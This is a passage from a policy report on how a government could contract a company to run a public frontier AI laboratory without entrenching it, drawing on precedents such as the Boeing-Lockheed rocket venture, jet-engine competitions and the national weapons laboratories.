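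The Pentagon argued that the venture would advance national security. The commission accepted this, although it said the deal would "cause significant anticompetitive harm", according to IndustryWeek's *U.S. Approves Boeing-Lockheed Rocket Venture Despite Concerns*. In October 2006 the commissioners voted 5–0 for a consent order, a binding settlement that lets a deal proceed on conditions.

The conditions dealt with the markets around the monopoly. Boeing and Lockheed Martin competed in satellites with some of the companies that needed their rockets, so the venture could not favour its owners' satellites over rivals' and had to keep rivals' technical secrets from its owners. Some contracts require a satellite maker to deliver its satellite in orbit, which lets it choose the rocket. According to the FTC (2006), the two owners also could not use those contracts to shut out new launch companies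 and protect the venture's monopoly.

The FTC's conditions did not restore competition between the two rockets. Its *Lockheed Martin Corporation, The Boeing Company, and United Launch Alliance, L.L.C* case summary describes them as a response to harms "not inextricably tied" to the security benefits. The order left the loss of competition alone because the security benefits depended on it. SpaceX, then a newcomer with no successful launch, objected in *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006) that the venture would end competition by putting all of both suppliers' business into one company.

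Competition eventually came from SpaceX, whose Falcon 9 rocket the Air Force certified for national-security launches in 2015, nine years after the order. The order may have helped by protecting newcomers, but NASA helped SpaceX much more by paying it to develop a rocket and then to carry cargo to the International Space Station. As a second government customer, NASA kept a competitor in business while the Pentagon bought from a monopoly.

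An AI laboratory with one operator would be in a similar position if the operator's parent also sold models to other agencies. The agency could borrow the two main conditions, barring the operator from favouring its parent when outside companies wanted to use the laboratory and from passing those companies' secrets to the parent. But ideas about training, which a researcher can carry in her head, are harder to contain than details of a satellite's weight and fittings. The conditions would also do nothing to keep other AI companies interested in running the laboratory.

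### How an award could strengthen an AI company

A company that ran a public cluster would gain some computing power even though the chips were for the laboratory's work, because some of that work would answer questions the company had too. Suppose the cluster had 100,000 chips and spent 30% of its time on experiments that the operator would otherwise have run for itself. This would add 3% to the computing power of a company with a million chips of its own, and 60% to that of a company with 50,000. The gain is therefore small for the companies that are already ahead, unless the public cluster is enormous. Eyre, in *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, sees a further risk among suppliers. Three companies dominate cloud computing and Nvidia dominates chip design, so an AI contract also brings them money, whoever runs the models.

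A public laboratory with unusual problems and plenty of chips could attract researchers who would not otherwise have joined the operator. They might later move to the parent company, already trained in its methods. But a company that sent 50 of its best people to the laboratory would have 50 fewer working on its products. Which effect was larger would depend mostly on whether the company hired new people for the laboratory or lent it existing staff.

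The operator would see restricted data that its competitors could not, such as results from weapons laboratories or records of how analysts work. Eyre warned that companies with privileged access to government data could use it to train their own products and become even harder to replace. He was writing about ordinary AI contracts under draft guidance from the Biden administration, but his point applies more strongly to a laboratory. A company could not lawfully put classified data into a public product, so the main benefit would come in selling to other secret programmes. Valuable unclassified scientific data would bring a larger commercial benefit, because it could improve products for drug or materials companies.

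Staff who ran a large training project at public expense would learn which ideas failed, and they would keep that knowledge even if rules separated the facility from the company's other businesses. This knowledge would probably be the operator's most valuable gain and the hardest for officials to control. The advantage from any one lesson would fade quickly, perhaps within a few months if new methods spread as fast as reasoning models did. But a steady supply of lessons over five years could keep the operator ahead throughout, particularly if it used them to improve the models that help with its own research.

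The operator's clearances and record of government work would help it compete for the next contract. Private customers might also see the award as a sign of quality, just as Anthropic says being blacklisted drove business away. Some customers and employees would dislike the company's association with the government, as many Google employees disliked its work on Project Maven.

If one of the three leaders won the contract, these advantages would strengthen its already strong position, but probably not enough to drive out the other two, which have their own money, chips and customers. Companies further behind would be in more danger, because they could lose staff and federal customers to the operator. Without them, the next contest would be a choice between two rivals.

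### How an award could help weaker companies

Reynolds and Kaiser show that a government can use its own facilities to build up competitors. An agency could hire an AI company from outside the leading three, ideally one with good researchers but too few chips. After five years the government might have a fourth company able to train the most capable models, and every later contest would have one more bidder.

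In the meantime, the government would have a weaker laboratory. In 1946 it could accept a worse offer from Reynolds because the war was over and it no longer needed most of the plants' output. An agency that needed the best possible models now would find it much harder to do the same. The plan could also fail outright if the company, like Meta in 2025, turned out to lack more than chips.

Sharing what the laboratory learned would be less risky, because the government would not have to pick the right company. It could publish the laboratory's methods or license them to every qualified American company on the same terms. Each company's private know-how would then be worth slightly less, and a rival bidding to take over the site would know more about how it worked.

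The Alcoa case suggests two limits to licensing. First, a licence doesn't provide the experience needed to use a method. Reynolds and Kaiser could use Alcoa's alumina process because they had working plants built around it and staff who knew how to run them. A company that received a paper describing the laboratory's training method would have neither. Second, the licence has to give the operator and its rivals the same rights to use improvements. If the operator could use its rivals' improvements free while they could not use one another's, the scheme would help the operator most, as the grant-backs did.

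Publication would also help foreign developers, including Chinese ones. An agency that wanted to prevent this would have to license only to companies it had vetted, which would favour firms with clearances and leave out many small ones. The operator might also develop its best ideas at its parent company instead if it expected the government to give them away.

### What an agency could measure

Effects are easiest to measure when they pass through systems the government owns. Others would occur inside the parent company, where officials could see little.

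| Possible advantage | What the agency could record | How well it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip-hours for each project, and whether the parent was studying the same question | Well for hours, less well for overlap |
| Staff | Moves between the site, the parent and rival companies | Well |
| Restricted data | Who opened which files, and whether the parent's models can repeat them | Well for copying, poorly for general lessons |
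| Learning | When the site first used a method, and when it appeared in the parent's products | Poorly without access to the parent's records |
| Standing | Each company's share of federal AI spending before and after the award | Fairly well, though other causes would also affect it |

The agency could test for copied data by planting unusual invented sentences in the restricted files and checking whether the parent's commercial models could complete them. If a model did, that would be strong evidence that the company had trained it on the files. Finding no such model would prove less, since the company could filter out the planted text or use the data in ways that leave no exact trace.

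Benchmark scores would be a bad way to judge the overall effect. Companies' rankings can change within weeks without any award, as Google's did in 2026. If an operator gained five points on its rivals during a contract, officials could not tell whether the laboratory had caused it, because they would have only a handful of companies to compare, all of them changing for other reasons.

Spending data would give a clearer picture if the agency began tracking each company's federal AI sales a few years before the award. It could then compare the operator's growth with that of the losing bidders, who make a better comparison than the whole industry because they too wanted the work and thought they could do it. Even so, the winner may already have been improving faster, which could be why it won. The Navy's choice of Westinghouse raises the same problem.

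The most useful figure to track would be the number of companies still willing and able to take over the site. The agency could ask companies about this in the request for information before the first award, then again in confidence every year or two, and ask any that had lost interest why. If they said that the operator's private data or its hold on staff with security clearances had put them off, officials would still have time to act before the next competition.

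## Contract terms that would make an AI operator easier to replace

A government has the most bargaining power over an operator before signing the first contract, while several companies still want the work. A company that would agree at that stage to help its successor take over might refuse five years later, when no other company knows the site. Most remedies for lock-in therefore belong in the first contract.

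The formula for an incumbent's power gives a rough way to compare contract terms. In the formula's first example, the incumbent could withhold 27.5% of its value. Of that, 10 percentage points come from the rival's weaker work, 13.5 from nine months of lost output and 4 from the switching cost.

### A separate company whose staff stay

The agency could require the winner to set up a separate company for the laboratory that employs the researchers. At a rebid, the new parent would take over those employees along with the building and the chips. The weapons laboratories changed operators in four or five months largely because this arrangement kept their staff in place. If a separate company cut the lost output from nine months to six, the incumbent could withhold 23% instead of 27.5%.

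A company with no valuable shares to offer would have difficulty recruiting good researchers. The agency could promise a bonus to everyone who stayed for a year after a change of operator. Paying $2 million each to 300 researchers would cost $600 million. In the example, a successor produces $750 million of value a month, so the bonuses would pay for themselves if they saved one month.

AI companies would also object that a separate staff cuts the laboratory off from their best people. The contract could let the parent company lend researchers but limit them to, say, a fifth of the research staff, and pair each one with a permanent employee. The laboratory would get some of the parent's newest methods, and a successor would inherit employees who had used them.

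### Owning the models, code, data and records

The government could own the weights of every model that the operator trains at the site, along with the software, the prepared data and the training records, so that a successor could continue from the latest model. Records of failed runs would help the successor avoid repeating them. If ownership cut the lost output from six months to four, the incumbent's share would fall from 23% to 20%.

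Files can be missing even when the government owns them. The agency could check for this twice a year by giving the stored files to an outside team and asking it to resume an old training run without the operator's help. The test would use some computing time, but it would show officials whether the files were complete and how long a real handover might take.

A company will want to keep whatever it brought to the site. The natural division is for the company to own what it made at its own expense and the government to own what it paid for. This division is hard to apply if the operator trains one of its private models further at the site, because the resulting model contains both company-owned and government-funded work. The contract could settle this in advance with a licence that lets any later operator use the company's material at that site only.

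A successor might also need the parent's unreleased models, if staff had come to rely on them for research. The agency could buy a year of continued access in advance at a fixed price. The Pentagon had similar protection when it required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude while the department switched to other models.

### What federal rules already require

The main federal policy on dependence on AI suppliers is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), a 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and still appears to be in force. Agencies' AI contracts must include terms against lock-in, such as knowledge transfer, portable data and models, clear prices, and rights to the code and models that a contractor produces under the contract. Once an agency decides not to extend a contract, it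 should work out with the supplier how to transfer the data and other products.

The memorandum has applied to new competitions and renewals since about the end of September 2025, so there has been little time to see whether its terms make suppliers easier to replace. It would probably not cover a frontier laboratory, because it exempts the intelligence agencies, AI for national security systems and most AI that agencies buy to carry out research. Officials could still copy its terms in a contract for one.

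The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has had trouble getting companies to accept such terms. Its first draft of a standard clause, in March 2026, let companies keep their underlying models but gave the government ownership of any custom developments and an irrevocable licence to use the models for any lawful purpose, according to Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause*. By June, GSA had dropped the sweeping licence and exempted trade secrets from the documentation companies must provide, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

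GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it widened the definition of a company's own material to include intellectual property the company developed independently of the contract. If the government dismisses a company for fault, the company's share of the decommissioning costs cannot exceed 25% of the order (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Even so, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thought parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of public-sector work (Will, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, 2026).

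GSA's retreat supports the objection that AI companies would refuse to hand over know-how, but GSA was mostly buying products that companies had developed with their own money. A laboratory operator would be spending public money, which gives the government a stronger claim to the results. The agency could publish draft terms before the first contest, ask each company which ones it would refuse, and score bids partly on what the company offered to leave behind. If every company refused the same term, officials would have to drop it or pay more for it, but they would find out before they depended on any operator.

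Eyre, writing for Vanderbilt University's policy programme, proposed further terms for the cloud services that AI systems run on. Agencies would buy from several cloud companies, ban fees for moving data out, and require each company to treat outside AI developers the same as its own. Using several clouds would suit storage and small experiments better than a large training run, which needs its chips close together. The equal-treatment rule would matter most if the laboratory rented chips from its operator's parent, because a successor could then keep renting them at the same price. Eyre thought officials could write most of these terms into individual contracts without a new law.

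### A duty to document and hand over methods

A successor that receives every file may still not know why the old operator made its choices, so the contract could require the operator to document its methods as it works and then train the new team during a paid overlap.

The Navy had some success with a similar arrangement in the 1980s. General Electric had designed the F404 engine for the F/A-18 fighter, and a rival, Pratt & Whitney, built engines to the same design. The two companies competed for the Navy's orders from 1986 to 1989. *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition* (Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues, 2012) examined this contest and one other for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that works for the Pentagon. It estimated that competition had cut prices by between 11% and 18% in the two contests.

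Pratt & Whitney could use GE's design because it already made fighter engines. An AI company close to the frontier could probably use a competitor's notes on training methods in the same way, but a newcomer would get less from them. The notes would also need constant updating, because those methods change much faster than engine designs.

Good documentation takes researchers' time. In the example, spending 5% of the laboratory's effort on it would cost $2.5 billion over five years, or more than three months of a successor's output. Short notes on major decisions and failed experiments would be a better use of money than a full manual, and AI models could draft many of them from the training logs. To discourage an operator from writing poor notes on purpose, the agency could refuse to grant an extra contract year until an outside team had reproduced a result from the notes.

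### A second operator kept at work

The government could also divide the work between two companies from the start and adjust each company's share according to its results. If one did badly, the other would already have security clearances, trained staff and experience of the government's needs. Officials could also compare the two companies' work.

The best-known precedent is the "Great Engine War". By February 1984, Pratt & Whitney had delivered more than 3,000 engines to the Air Force, according to James Rodriguez's *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*. Woolsey and colleagues cite accounts that the company failed to fix reliability problems and charged high prices for spare parts. The Air Force divided the next year's order, buying GE engines for its F-16s and Pratt & Whitney engines for its F-15s, as GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984)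 describes. The two companies then competed every year until 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

The estimate of 11% to 18% also covers this contest. Woolsey and colleagues compared the prices the Air Force paid with those predicted from Pratt & Whitney's earlier record, so the estimate depends on how well they projected that record. It also leaves out the cost of supporting a second supplier. Rodriguez thought the Air Force's own forecast of $3 billion in savings over 20 years was hard to confirm.

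The change in the companies' behaviour is clearer. During the contest, they accepted fixed-price development contracts and gave the Air Force warranties and rights to the technical data for spare parts. Woolsey and colleagues found no firm evidence that competition made the engines more reliable, because engines outside the contest were just as reliable. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and Glennan, 1993) attributes the success of both engines partly to the low risk of adapting existing designs. An AI company that already trains its own models would have a similar advantage as a second operator.

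The Pentagon later considered paying for a second engine for the F-35 fighter. Woolsey and colleagues estimated that developing, buying and maintaining it would cost an extra $8.8 billion in 2006 dollars. Competition would have had to cut purchase prices by 40% to recover this, far more than any earlier engine contest had achieved. If the companies had competed for maintenance work as well, an 18% saving would have been enough.

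Sullivan (2007), a GAO director, was more optimistic in *Analysis of Costs for the Joint Strike Fighter Engine Program*. He estimated that the extra cost would be $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion and that savings of 10.3% to 12.3% would recover it. Much of the difference comes from maintenance, where GAO assumed no extra cost and Woolsey and colleagues counted $4.6 billion. A Pentagon cost group also expected no net saving, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It’s Still a Question of Short-term Economics*. The Pentagon cancelled the engine in 2011. Congress had provided about $2.5 billion for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine*.

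A second AI operator would raise the same question of cost. Splitting a computing cluster in half would also limit each operator to training a smaller model, whereas half of an order for 3,000 engines is still enough to keep a factory busy. An uneven split would do less damage. In Sullivan's figures, giving one company 70% of the engines cost $900 million less than giving each company half. A laboratory might give its main operator 80% of the chips and the second operator the rest for smaller experiments and checking the main operator's results.

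If this cut the lost output to one month and the switching cost from $2 billion to $500 million, the incumbent's share would fall from 20% to 12.5%, which is worth at most $3.75 billion to the government over five years. If the second operator also did useful research, not all of its budget would be an extra cost. It would not necessarily take staff from the incumbent either, since a competing company would bring researchers who would never have worked there.

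The United States has long had two laboratories doing the same kind of secret work. In 1952 the government opened Livermore as a second centre for designing nuclear weapons, partly because some scientists thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. Livermore's first tests, in 1953 and 1954, failed, but by 1960 it had produced the warhead for the Navy's first submarine-launched missile. The two laboratories competed to design new weapons, and since the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992 they have checked each other's judgements about ageing warheads.

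This rivalry gave the government a choice of designs but not of operators, because the University of California ran both laboratories for more than fifty years. Later, the same four organisations were on the winning teams at both. A government that wanted an alternative operator would have to bar any one AI company from holding both contracts.

Energy Department officials also told GAO that some research needs several operators to work together, which would be harder if they competed more directly. To limit this problem, the agency could reserve part of the budget for joint projects and let the two companies compete for the rest.

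### A government team able to take over

If no company would bid, the government's only alternative might be its own staff. Government engineers could work inside the operator's research groups to learn how to run the cluster and judge the results. Suppose this team could produce only $6 billion of work a year, compared with the incumbent's $10 billion. With the original delay and switching cost, the incumbent could still withhold 53% of its value, but without the team there would be no limit. Zupan thought a city's ability to run its own cable system had restrained cable companies in much the same way.

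The Energy Department uses its own employees to run one of its 17 national laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which studies fossil fuels and other energy sources. The laboratory has no outside operator to replace, which shows that federal staff can run a research centre themselves. It is a weak precedent for AI, where the private sector pays far more than the government for the same skills.

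GAO did not compare the laboratory's results with those of the other 16, which did more than 99% of the national laboratories' work for outside customers in fiscal year 2012. Their larger share could reflect differences in size and purpose as much as quality.

Even a team that only judged the operator would need to be much stronger than the department's usual oversight. In fiscal year 2014 the department had about 13,000 federal employees and about 94,000 contractor employees. Sixty engineers paid $1 million each would cost $60 million a year, which is little for a laboratory producing $10 billion of value, but federal pay rules would make it hard to pay such salaries. A non-profit research organisation could employ the engineers instead, if it had no ties to the operator.

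The Pentagon has begun to build part of this ability. A 2025 law required it to set up a team to assess AI models by June 2026 and finish a department-wide assessment framework by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Testing a finished model takes different skills from training one, so this team would help officials judge an operator but could not replace it.

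### The risk of theft

Several of these remedies would give more people access to valuable models and methods. Suppose that each organisation holding a copy of the model has a 5% chance of having it stolen in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft over five years would be about 23% with one organisation and 40% with two. A stolen model could do more harm than a few months of poor service from the operator.

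The government can reduce this risk without giving up the remedies. The outside team that tests the stored files could work on site, with no way to copy them out. A second operator could train its own models and see the incumbent's models only if it won the main contract. Government engineers would already have clearances, and the stored copy could sit on a machine with no connection to outside networks.

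Keeping everything with one operator is not safe either. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos years before the second US weapons laboratory, Livermore, existed. Still, for the most dangerous models, an agency might reasonably choose one operator and a well-tested set of files rather than two operators.

### How long the contract should last

Energy Department officials told GAO that long contract terms encourage investment in staff. An AI company that might lose the work in two years would have less reason to train people, build software carefully or start research that is slow to produce results.

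The table shows the share the incumbent could withhold over different terms. Both columns assume the rival produces 90% as much as the incumbent. The slow handover takes nine months of output and $2 billion, and the quick one takes one month of output and $500 million.

| Length of contract | Slow handover | Quick handover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% | 16% |
| 3 years | 39% | 14% |
| 5 years | 28% | 13% |
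| 10 years | 19% | 11% |

A short contract is dangerous if the government has done nothing to make the handover easier. If the handover is quick, the contract's length matters much less, and officials can choose a shorter term to respond to changes in AI. The share never falls below 10%, because an easier handover doesn't make the rival itself better.

Ordinary AI purchases can have short terms. GSA's agreement with OpenAI for discounted access to ChatGPT lasts 27 months (Jamison 2026, *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*). But the Energy Department starts planning the next award at least two years before a laboratory contract expires. With that lead time, planning for the award after a 27-month operating contract would begin within three months of the operator's arrival.

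A short contract also has little effect if officials always renew it. The contract to run the Jet Propulsion Laboratory lasts only five years at a time, yet NASA has never opened it to competition.

A five-year contract with a formal review in the third year could be a reasonable compromise. Officials would compare the site's models with the best private ones, repeat the test of the stored files and ask other companies whether they wanted to bid. A good operator would keep the remaining years and could earn more. If the review went badly, the agency would have two years to rebid the contract, about as long as its planning normally takes.
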